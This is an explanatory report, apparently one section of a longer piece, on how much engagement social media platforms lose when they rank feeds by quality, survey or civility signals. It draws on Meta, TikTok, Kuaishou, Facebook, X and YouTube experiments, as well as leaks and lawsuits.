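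| YouTube | −7% | Not included | Not included |

On Facebook, hiding one item in twenty reduced time spent by about as much as reordering the whole feed. Hiding therefore seems to reduce time spent far more per post affected, which fits the earlier worked example, where deletion lost about twice as much engagement as reordering for the same gain in quality. But the estimates are too noisy to establish a difference, and the two experiments changed feeds in different ways. Hiding removed nearly three-quarters of the toxicity people saw, while the rankers were designed to promote civility more broadly and kept toxic posts in the feed, but lower down. No experiment has yet randomly assigned people to have the same toxic posts either hidden or moved to the bottom.

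The closest match is Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, which demoted about a tenth of the feed, not much more than the share of Twitter items that the extension hid in 2022. Time on X fell slightly, according to The Decoder, and hiding toxic posts on Twitter reduced time there by an estimated 1%. Neither result rules out a larger drop. Even with the published errors, the interval for Twitter runs from a 10% decrease to a 7% increase.

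Reddit's results suggest that the time a platform loses also depends on whether its rivals' feeds are changed. When the extension filtered Facebook, Twitter and YouTube but not Reddit, people spent more time on Reddit and similar sites. When Stray and colleagues reordered Reddit along with Facebook and X, time spent on Reddit fell by more than a tenth, while time spent on X rose.

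## What have platforms found when they tested quality and survey signals themselves?

In tests that Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou have published since 2024, survey-based signals slightly raised engagement or retention and reduced complaints about bad content. The outside experiments described so far mostly found that people spent less time on the platforms, though the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. The results differ partly because the platforms made much smaller changes to their feeds, and partly because companies choose which of their tests to publish.

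### A question about coming back

At a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up, several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that others did not. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a survey question written to predict retention. The researchers work at Meta and describe the test site only as a large social media platform.

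Right after recommending a video, the platform asked some users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like that one, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The survey appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped. The team collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, and weighted them to correct for differences between people who answer surveys and those who don't. Separate surveys asked whether a video was worth the user's time and how well it matched their interests.

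The researchers first interviewed eight Americans to check that people understood the question as being about the future. When they compared the three surveys, users' average answers to this question for a type of content had a correlation of 0.63 with those for "worth your time" and 0.58 with those for interest, so the questions overlap but aren't interchangeable. Answers to this question also shared little information with likes, watch time and other engagement signals.

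The main check was whether an answer helped to predict if the person would come back to watch videos the next day:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Past behavior, content and demographics | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| The same, plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

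Only the question about returning significantly improved predictions of who would come back. This may be because people who are fond of an app are likely both to say they will return and to do so, whichever video they have just seen. The model already had 28 days of each person's behavior, which accounts for some of that fondness but probably not all of it. Only a live test can show whether ranking on the answers changes what people do.

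### From a few answers to a score for every video

A platform can survey only a tiny share of views, so it has to estimate the answers for the rest. Kuaishou shows its survey on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). That is less than one answer per 10,000 views.

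Bakhshi and colleagues predicted survey answers with logistic regression, which gives each input one weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as yes, "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as no, and dropped the neutral answers. The inputs are data the platform already has for any user and video, such as the predicted chance of a like, the video's topic and past negative feedback. The model can therefore estimate p, the probability of a yes, for videos that nobody has answered a survey about.

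The estimate enters at the final stage of ranking, after the platform has calculated its usual score:

- If p is above 0.76, the ranker adds a fixed boost, α.
- If p is below 0.38, the ranker subtracts β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise the score stays the same.

In this invented example, α is 0.05 and β is 0.5:

| Video | Usual score | p | Adjustment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "You won't believe what happened next" | 1.00 | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
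| B: football highlights | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.95 |
| C: guitar lesson | 0.92 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.97 |

The order changes from A, B, C to C, B, A. If p were between 0.38 and 0.76 for all three videos, the order would not change. The value model described earlier adds λ times the signal to every post, whereas this ranker gives up engagement only when the prediction is fairly confident.

Even the confident predictions are often wrong. Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that users would come back for 80% of boosted videos, and the lower one so that they would not come back for 60% of demoted videos. About four in ten demotions are therefore mistakes, although the demotion is small when p is just below the threshold.

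Survey answers are valuable because they differ from engagement, but the model has to predict them largely from engagement data. Anything in the answers that this data cannot predict has no effect on the feed. The predicted answers therefore partly reweight the existing predictions, which may help explain why adding them did not reduce engagement.

### The live test

Bakhshi and colleagues ran the new ranker against the old one for 14 days and published these changes:

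| Outcome | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.03% | 0.004% to 0.056% |
| Communication activity | +0.05% | 0.01% to 0.09% |
| Like rate | +0.17% | 0.07% to 0.27% |
| Skip rate | −0.19% | −0.27% to −0.10% |
| Reported content | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
| Negative feedback | −1.53% | −1.62% to −1.43% |
| "Not interested" taps | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |

The researchers label the changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another. Percentages make more sense, because sessions per user is a count and cannot change by percentage points.

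The gain in sessions is tiny. If the average user opened the app ten times a day, it would amount to one extra visit per user about every 11 months. Detecting a change this small probably took tens of millions of users. Reports and negative feedback fell by a far larger percentage, and those results are far more certain, but the falls were still only about 1% or 2%.

A slight gain is consistent with the theory, since the weight was small and the ranker was presumably not maximizing sessions exactly. Bakhshi and colleagues give results for only one setting of α and β, so we cannot tell how much stronger the adjustment would have to be to reduce engagement.

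The reported results include only statistically significant changes and give no figure for time spent or revenue. People could have liked more videos and skipped fewer while watching for slightly less time. A platform deciding whether to copy the change would want to know whether that happened, especially if its ad revenue depends on watch time.

Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that this kind of ranking can resolve longstanding trade-offs between growth and responsibility, but the test supports a narrower claim. Its signal estimates whether users will return to the platform, which the company already wants, and the fall in reported content was a by-product. A signal for civility or accuracy would not automatically serve the company's interests.

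### Three more surveys in live ranking

Engagement also rose slightly and complaints fell in other companies' tests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey asking how well a video matches the user's interests. As in the previous test, a small model learns to predict the answers from the main ranker's existing predictions. Its output feeds into the value model and helps choose candidate videos at an earlier stage. When it predicts that a video truly interests someone, it is right 63% of the time, compared with 48% for the rules Meta used before.

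Kuaishou's method works inside the ranking model. Li and colleagues added a separate branch to the neural network to learn from answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?", so that the much more plentiful clicks would not outweigh them. This branch then trains the main model to score satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. The weight on satisfaction in training serves the same purpose as λ, so the value model doesn't need an extra term.

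TikTok's approach is closest to the standard formula. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes surveys asking whether users liked a video and whether it was suitable for TikTok. A model predicts the answers, and the ranker adds a weighted sum of the predictions to its other scores. Some users are much more willing to answer than others, so answers from reluctant users are weighted more heavily. An answer from someone with a 1% chance of replying counts ten times as much as one from someone with a 10% chance.

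| Survey | Length of test | Retention | Engagement | Complaints and bad content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return for similar posts (Bakhshi and colleagues) | 14 days | Sessions +0.03% | Like rate +0.17% | Reported content −1.36% |
| Match with interests (Meta) | Not given | Improved, no figure | "Total user engagement" +5.2% | Integrity violations −0.34% |
| Satisfaction (Li and colleagues) | 7 days | +0.04% | Time in app +0.34% and +0.40% | "Dissatisfied" answers −0.65% and −1.13% |
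| Liking and suitability (Yu and colleagues) | Not given | +0.01% | No figure | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |

Li and colleagues give two figures because they tested the method in two parts of the service. TikTok's retention figure comes from a long-term test of one improvement to the survey model, not of the whole survey signal. It means about one more user in 10,000 stayed.

Meta's 5.2% gain is unusually large compared with the other results. Platforms usually consider a change of a fraction of 1% a success, as the section on measurement showed. Meta tested the model on more than 10 million users but doesn't define "total user engagement" or give a margin of error. The figure may mostly reflect likes, shares and follows, which Meta reports all rose and which can change much more than time spent.

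The Kuaishou comparison has a different weakness. The control group used the old model without the extra branch, so the new model was larger and also used more information. Some of the 0.4% gain in time could come from its size. The survey also appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it misses users who are annoyed enough to leave a video at once.

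Better survey scores are weaker evidence of real improvement when the ranker was trained to raise them. In Meta's test, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.8%, which mainly shows that the training worked. Changes in outcomes outside the survey, such as reports or return visits, are more informative.

The two Meta papers also differ on the value of the interest survey. Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers about interest did not help predict who would return the next day, while Meta reports that ranking on those answers improved retention. Both findings can be true, because a person's interest in one video may barely affect whether they return tomorrow, while a ranker that improves hundreds of recommendations for everyone could still bring a few more people back. A survey's ability to predict individual behavior is therefore an unreliable guide to the effect of ranking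 on its answers.

### Pinterest

Pinterest presents itself as the main example of a platform that ranks on more than engagement. According to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, its other signals come from in-app surveys and independent quality assessments, usually by human labelers. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* adds that the surveys cover qualities such as "inspiration" and "relevance". Pinterest uses the surveys to evaluate new models before launch and to diagnose problems.

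The platform therefore uses the survey to decide which changes to launch as well as to rank content. A change that raised clicks but made the feed less inspiring could fail the launch test, even if its ranking score included no survey term. Neither account includes the effect on engagement.

Fortune (2025) reports that Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, chose to put users' long-term wellbeing ahead of short-term engagement and turned off social features for users under 16. The share price fell by 26%, but people born since the late 1990s now make up over 40% of Pinterest's users. Fortune calls the gamble a success. The change was not tested in an experiment, however, so we cannot know how Pinterest would have grown without it. The fall in the share price reflects investors' fears, which may be very different from what the change cost.

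Pinterest may also be unusual. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studied feeds across the industry, found that using surveys directly in ranking is "far from pervasive". Platforms worry that survey answers are noisy and that interruptions annoy people, so many use surveys only to track general sentiment. The workshop's figure of five platforms out of seven came from a group of large companies that had agreed to discuss the subject.

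### Facebook's earlier experiments

Facebook tried several of these ideas years earlier, and internal documents leaked in 2021 by the former employee Frances Haugen describe some of the results. In 2018 the company changed its feed to favor "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends. The change mainly reweighted engagement and did not depend on a quality score. In a test against users on the old system, the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Other measures, such as whether the feed was relevant or showed people who mattered to the user, barely changed.

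Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between those with the new ranking and those kept on the old one for six months. This null result is more informative than most because a survey of that size would usually detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations if half of the people surveyed had the old ranking, and about 0.03 if only a tenth did.

The survey could not detect effects that reached both groups. If publishers responded to the new ranking by writing angrier posts, people in the holdout would have seen those posts too. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta, told Hendrix that many publishers said the company's incentives were leading them to publish things they were not proud of.

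It is unclear how much the 2018 shift reduced engagement on Facebook. Press accounts often attribute a loss of about 50 million hours a day to it. Cunningham and colleagues do not include that figure among the experimental results they collected, and a company-wide total could not separate the effect of the new ranking from the effects of other changes made around the same time. Facebook kept the new system but scaled back part of it in 2021 with the change to political posts described earlier.

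In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad "for the world". According to an internal document, the question was meant to support models that would demote posts likely to cause unwanted negative experiences. Former employees have said that the company chose this wording because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can use an innocuous survey like this to justify a demotion that would otherwise be controversial.

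Journalists have reported that demoting "bad for the world" posts made people open Facebook less often, and that the company then launched a weaker version. If these reports are accurate, this would be the clearest case of a platform choosing a smaller λ to protect engagement. But the internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite cover only the survey and its purpose, so the drop in sessions and the decision to launch a weaker version remain unconfirmed.

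The evidence of benefit is firmer for the "worth your time" survey. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted survey answers to the ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for engagement. Facebook wrote publicly in 2021 about using such predictions in ranking, so it evidently considered any loss of engagement acceptable.

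In the newer tests by Bakhshi and colleagues, however, answers to "worth your time", the question that had reduced misinformation, did not predict whether people would return. Which question a platform asks therefore depends on whether it wants to reduce misinformation or improve retention, because a question that helps with one may do little for the other.

Facebook also built a model to predict dislikes, using signals such as taps on the "X" that removes a post from the feed. People give negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but the X appears on every post and costs much less than a survey. Jonathan Stray told Hendrix that these taps strongly correlate with what users would say if asked about the post.

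Ranking with the dislike model raised survey scores for "worth your time" by 3.3%, for helping people understand political issues by 3.9% and for leading to useful political discussions by 4.3%. The prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. These gains are larger than most in the recent tests. They are also more convincing than a survey model's effect on its own survey, because the dislike model learned from taps and improved answers to separate questions. Again, the effect on engagement is unpublished, and Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether Facebook launched this version.

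A signal based on dislikes is also easier to manipulate than a survey sent to random users, because groups can report or dismiss their opponents' posts to bury them. Some platforms limit how much such actions count, or give each user a trust score. Facebook found that negative reactions from a diverse set of people were a useful sign of a low-quality source, and this signal is harder for one group to fake.

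Broader measures rarely move as much as narrow ones. Cunningham and colleagues quote one platform as saying that "a narrow scope works": a company can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but raising general wellbeing is much harder. Even a narrow problem can improve only in part. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had reduced the severity of the bullying users reported but not how common it was.

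Facebook and YouTube have also tested quality signals for longer, and in both cases the early effect on activity later reversed.

### What lawsuits have revealed

Lawsuits over harm to young people have made public some of Meta's estimates of how safety changes would affect usage, although these concern settings and features. Tech Oversight (2025), an advocacy group, summarizes court filings according to which Instagram's growth team had concluded by 2020 that making teenagers' accounts private by default would lose 1.5 million monthly active teens a year. The filings present this as the reason Meta did not make the change at the time. The figure was a forecast, and the company's opponents made it public, but it shows that staff estimated how many users a safety measure would lose and expected a sizable loss.

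A better-documented case is Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on posts. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) reports that tests on Facebook and Instagram reduced revenue, advertising and engagement metrics. It also reports that likes became less important to teenagers and that their wellbeing improved. However, an internal Instagram study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that negative social comparison fell by 2% and general wellbeing did not change.

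Meta dropped the option to hide like counts on Facebook and launched it on Instagram in May 2021, switched off by default. According to an internal document quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the feature on, while 35% left them hidden when it was on by default. Switching it off by default therefore cut use by a factor of nearly fifty, and presumably removed most of the feature's benefits and drawbacks.

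Low use of optional features has since become a point of dispute in court. ABC7's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) covers a trial in which California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accuse Meta of harming young users. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected when a lawyer for the states stressed how few people used a feature that encourages taking breaks.

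None of these disclosures measures what safer ranking would cost. For example, the revenue lost from hiding likes is a poor guide to the cost of demoting toxic posts, because hiding likes removes a reason for people to post and check back, whatever their feed contains.

### Which results become public

A change to ranking has to pass several filters before outsiders read about it. Teams propose changes they expect to do well on the metrics used to judge their work, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute finds are often tied closely to engagement. The company then launches the changes that pass its tests, and researchers write papers about some of them. A civility signal that cut time spent by 1% would probably fail an early filter.

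This selection also inflates small gains, as it does in small studies, which is called the winner's curse. If the true gain in sessions were half the reported 0.03%, a test as precise as the one by Bakhshi and colleagues would show a significant gain only about a fifth of the time, and those significant gains would average about 0.033%. The fall in reported content does not have this problem, because it is more than twenty standard errors from zero.

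A large platform may also run thousands of tests a year, so some changes with no effect will show a statistically significant gain by chance. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes a remedy called experiment splitting, in which a company uses part of the data to pick the winning version and the rest to measure its effect. None of the survey tests above is reported to have used this method.

Companies can also publish a test without the results that would show its effect on engagement. Yu and colleagues say they check whether likes and shares rise, but they give no results for likes, shares or watch time. The change that produced their figures for reports and dislikes could therefore have raised viewing, lowered it or left it unchanged.

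Leaks and lawsuits also skew the available evidence, because people who copy or demand internal documents are usually looking for signs that a company knew about a harm and ignored it. GDN Online's *US court alleges Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm* describes filings about Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filings allege that Meta ended the research instead of publishing it. The study did not test ranking, but if the allegation is true, it directly shows that unfavorable results can stay hidden.

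Court documents are therefore likely to overrepresent changes that a company rejected and that reduced engagement, just as company papers overrepresent changes that reduced it little or not at all. The two biases do not cancel out, since they concern different kinds of change. Haugen's leak is less one-sided than either source, because it included routine reports of successes such as the dislike model. But the published summaries of the leak often give a change's benefit without the loss in engagement.

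Stray told Hendrix that companies also keep these results from one another for competitive reasons, so a smaller platform may not know what a larger one learned years ago. The published tests at least show that some survey signals can be added to a ranker at a low weight without a visible loss of sessions or likes. To learn how quickly engagement falls as the weight increases, outsiders would need results for several weights on the same signal, including those the company rejected because they reduced engagement too much.

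## How much engagement is lost when engagement ranking is removed?

Outsiders can at least see what happens when a platform stops ranking by engagement altogether. Most such tests replace the ranker with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Over three months in 2020, switching to a chronological feed cut time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. These results give a sense of scale for the losses from adding a societal signal, which are usually smaller, although a signal with a very large weight could reduce engagement even more.

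### Switching the ranker on and off at X

In 2023, X let users choose between "For you", a feed ranked by its algorithm, and "Following", which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About three-quarters of the 4,965 people in the final sample had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the experiment shows the effect of switching the ranker off as well as on.

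| | Ranker switched on | Ranker switched off |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Effect on engagement index (standard deviations) | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.03 to 0.25 | −0.12 to 0.01 |
| Using X at least as much as before: switched | 82.1% | 78.9% |
| Using X at least as much as before: did not switch | 76.8% | 80.5% |

The ranker increased engagement among people who were new to it. Removing it for people who were used to it had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

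One possible reason is that the ranker changes whom people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. Someone who leaves the ranked feed keeps the accounts they found there, so their chronological feed still benefits from the ranker's past recommendations. Gauthier and colleagues use this to explain why political opinions shifted only when the ranker was switched on. It could also apply to engagement, but the two engagement effects differ in size by only about 1.3 standard errors, so the difference may be due to chance.

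The engagement index is based on people's reports of their own use of X, and it cannot be converted into minutes. Self-reports may also miss real changes. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes an experiment that gave Twitter users a week of each feed. The content changed a great deal, but users' reports about the platform and their news hardly changed.

### Larger losses in earlier tests

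Tests that recorded behavior directly found clearer losses:

| Platform | Replacement feed | Period measured | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Partly chronological | 10 days | 3% of time, still growing |
| Facebook, 2020 | Chronological | 3 months | About 20% of time |
| Instagram, 2020 | Chronological | 3 months | About 10% of time |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Chronological | Years | About 38% of daily impressions |
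| Indian video app, 2023 | Random | 1 month | 35% of time, 14% of posts viewed |

Cunningham and colleagues collected the Facebook, Instagram and Twitter figures. Staff from several platforms also told them that users in long-running chronological groups spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back, and that these effects lasted for months or years. The 2018 test probably ended too early to show the full loss.

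The 2020 figures come from a study that academics ran with Meta during the US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) moved consenting users to chronological feeds and found no significant change in polarization or political knowledge. The participants used the platforms more than most people do, so lighter users might react differently. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, participants who kept the normal feed spent 73% more time than the average monthly user, and those on the chronological feed spent 37% more.

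Some of the lost time went to other apps that still ranked by engagement. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that people on the chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

The experiment in India went further by removing personalization. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, the economist Aarushi Kalra reports that the app showed about two million users randomly chosen posts, while about six million kept the normal feed. Users did not have to volunteer, so the sample is less unusual than those in most outside studies. The analysis covers 231,814 active users who read Hindi. In the first month, those shown random posts spent about 4.5 hours on the app instead of nearly 7.

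They also saw 27% fewer toxic posts, partly because they saw 14% fewer posts overall. The toxic share fell by only about 15%. Kalra (2026), in *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, attributes the fall in toxic exposure mainly to lower app use among people with a taste for such posts. A platform might achieve the same reduction with less loss of engagement by demoting toxic posts directly.

In the Indian study, time fell two and a half times as much as posts viewed, so the 38% loss of impressions on Twitter could correspond to a quite different loss of time. But the study's two measures may not cover the same viewing. Average time was close to seven hours a month before the experiment and stayed close to that for the control group during it, yet the average number of posts viewed was 1,087 before and about 250 during.

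### A large change that kept the ranker

A platform can change a feed substantially without losing this much time, as long as it keeps ranking by engagement. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), another part of the 2020 election study, demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. It used the strongest demotion that would not leave some feeds nearly empty. Over three months, like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group.

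According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, this intervention did not reduce time spent. Yet it reduced the share of like-minded content about three times as much as the chronological feed did, which lowered that share only to 48.1%. People also saw less uncivil content and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation.

The ranker probably limited the loss by choosing the most engaging of the remaining posts. People engaged less with like-minded content in total, but were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw. A modest loss of time spent is still possible because, by the formula given earlier, an experiment on 23,377 people would often fail to detect a loss of less than about 4%, even with equal groups and a good adjustment for earlier use.

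### From the worked example to minutes

The earlier worked example measured losses as a percentage of the engagement advantage, which is how much more engaging the chosen posts are than average ones. Removing the ranker gives up roughly all of that advantage. If doing so loses 20% of the time spent on Facebook, then giving up a tenth of the advantage should lose about 2%. The table applies this to the case where engagement and quality are unrelated:

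| Weight on quality (λ) | Attainable quality reached | Engagement advantage lost | Implied loss of Facebook time | Implied loss of Instagram time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 10.6% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 71% | 29.3% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Quality alone | 100% | 100% | 20% | 10% |

This rough conversion assumes that time falls in proportion to the engagement advantage, that new posts are about as engaging as the average candidate, and that the platform starts from pure engagement ranking. Still, it suggests that a platform could get almost half of the attainable quality while losing about a tenth of what it would lose by dropping the ranker.

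The results of the outside experiments are plausible when compared with the loss from removing ranking. Stray and colleagues reported a 7% fall in time spent on Facebook for their two civility rankers, which only reordered posts Facebook had already selected. That is about a third of the loss from removing ranking.

### Why a signal could lose more than this

Ranking for a societal goal can lose more engagement than removing the ranker. In the worked example with a correlation of −0.5, a weight of 2 on quality loses the whole engagement advantage. Ranking by quality alone loses one and a half times the advantage, or about 30% of time spent on Facebook by the same conversion. A random feed would lose less because it doesn't favor less engaging posts.

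A chronological feed can also be worse than a ranked one for both engagement and quality. On Facebook in 2020, people with a chronological feed spent less time on the platform, and the share of untrustworthy content they saw was 70% higher. On Instagram, that share was 20% higher. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* explains that Meta's ranker demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation, while the chronological feed does not. On Twitter, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher in the long-running chronological group.

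Content quality improved in other ways. Platformer reports that the chronological feed cut hateful and intolerant content on Facebook by almost half. On X, posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the ranked one. So the effect on quality depends on what the ranker was demoting. In India, it also depended on the user. People who had seen the largest number of toxic posts before the experiment saw 49% fewer in a random feed, but those who had seen the fewest saw about 13 a month instead of 10.

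None of these tests isolates the effect of engagement predictions, because switching off the ranker also removes its other terms. Cunningham and colleagues add that the "chronological" feeds usually keep some quality filters and rules for variety. A test that removed only the engagement predictions might give a different result.

Chronological feeds can also start at a disadvantage when people have built up their connections under a ranker. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that Facebook's pool of posts works only with ranking, because a chronological feed mixes friends' posts with everything from every page and group a user has joined, and doesn't limit accounts that post constantly. If people knew they would see everything, they might join fewer groups, and time spent might then fall less when ranking is removed. On X, by contrast, the accounts that people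 discovered through the ranker may make the chronological feed more engaging.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would lead users to engage less on average but spread their engagement more evenly over the accounts they already follow.

### Do people value what the ranker adds?

Engagement ranking can add a lot to the time people spend on a platform without showing them much more of what they say they want. Twitter's internal tests had shown that its ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues showed 806 Twitter users about 20 tweets each, ten from the top of their ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts they followed, and asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The ranked tweets scored only 0.06 standard deviations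 higher than the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the ranked ones scored 0.18 standard deviations lower.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by these answers. They gave each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. This simulated feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based feed.

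However, almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Readers also felt no better about the other side with the simulated feed than with the engagement-based one. Asking people what they want to see could therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it less divisive.

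When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, many tweets tied because users had only three possible answers. The original version broke ties at random. When ties were instead broken in favor of tweets without hostility towards the other side, the feed contained far less of this hostility and did not show people more from their own side. This resembles adding a bridging signal with a very small weight, since it never overrides a stated preference.

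The simulation cannshow how much engagement a platform would lose, because nobody used the new feeds. The pool of candidate tweets was also very small, and the ranker had picked about half of it for engagement. A larger pool might contain enough civil tweets from the other side to satisfy people who would welcome them.

In a more recent experiment, described in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), researchers gave 2,000 Bluesky users an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified" feed for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The diversified feed reduced the influence of the accounts that engagement ranking amplifies most, regardless of what they posted. Its users saw fewer toxic and political posts than users of the engagement-based feed and said they enjoyed the platform more. Northwestern University (2026) reports that people also had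 a positive experience with the chronological feed.

William Brady, who led the research, told Kellogg Insight that the trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping engagement "may be overstated". He said people did not leave the diversified feed out of boredom. But neither account includes how much time people spent on each feed, and the tests on Facebook and Twitter suggest that time can fall considerably even when people's stated preferences hardly differ.

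## Do the costs shrink, grow or reverse over months and years?

Changes that improve a feed's quality can reduce engagement at first and increase it later. This happened in four known cases at Facebook and YouTube, but only two of them tested quality signals in ranking, and few numbers are public. Losses can also grow over time, as they did when platforms stopped ranking by engagement. No public result shows which of these would happen with a civility or bridging signal.

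### Early losses that reversed

The longest known test of quality signals was under way at Facebook by 2019. The company ranked the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users, called the minimal-integrity holdout, with fewer quality terms than everyone else's. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, and their impressions were about 0.4% higher. Switching off the penalties for clickbait and "ad farms" (presumably sites built mainly to show ads) made the biggest difference. Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) describes clickbait headlines as those that deliberately leave out crucial information or mislead people. After two years, the holdout group was less active than other users.

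The quality terms reduced impressions by about 0.4% in the first month and increased activity within two years. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month result from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They don't report the size of the later increase, a margin of error or any results in between, so the holdout group could have fallen behind after three months or after twenty.

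The comparison may also have changed during the test. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) warn that many long experiments test a product that the company keeps updating. Their paper summarizes a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. If Facebook added or improved quality terms during the two years, the later loss would partly reflect those changes, not only the terms that had lowered impressions in the first month.

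(The name can cause confusion. Meta also uses "integrity holdouts" for tests in which it temporarily leaves a small share of rule-breaking posts up to measure the effect of its enforcement.)

YouTube's result came sooner. The company demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and after three weeks watch time was down 0.5%. By three months, it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. These figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, whom John Doerr quotes in a book. A typical launch test of one or two weeks would have ended before the recovery.

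Even when a loss reverses, the platform takes time to make up what it lost. If a change reduces watch time by 0.5% for two months and then raises it by 0.1%, the platform needs another ten months to break even. Nobody has published the size of YouTube's eventual gain, so its break-even time is unknown.

The table adds two cases that did not involve a quality signal in the feed.

| Change | Early result | Later result | Original source |
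|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality terms | Impressions +0.4% at one month | Lower activity at two years | Internal document, then a journalist's book |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time −0.5% at three weeks | Watch time above the holdout at three months | Executive quoted in a book |
| YouTube ranked by watch time as well as clicks, 2012 | Fewer clicks | Higher retention | Executive's account from 2021 |
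| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year | Company blog post from 2022 |

YouTube's 2012 switch is the weakest evidence of the four. Goodrow described it nine years later, and Cunningham and colleagues report no figures. Unless YouTube kept some users on the old ranking for comparison, retention could have risen for other reasons, such as the spread of smartphones. Watch time was also an incomplete measure of quality. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reports that YouTube was developing a new metric, "quality watch time", to favor videos more acceptable to advertisers and the public.

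The notification test had a control group and ran for more than a year. In a post about it titled "Notifications: Why less is more", Facebook's analytics team reported that the change raised both satisfaction and use of the app. According to Sigerson and colleagues, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year, though they do not say by how much.

Meta has since reported cutting notifications on Instagram too, sending fewer to very active users, who were likely to see the content anyway (Meta, 2022). *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (Meta, 2025) reports significantly fewer notifications per day and a higher click-through rate. But a higher rate can still bring fewer visits. For example, ten notifications with a 5% chance of a click bring 0.5 visits on average, while six with a 7% chance bring 0.42.

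### How common are reversals?

Most experts at the workshop thought an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. They also thought reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make more interesting stories. Microsoft reported that it found no experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. In a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time.

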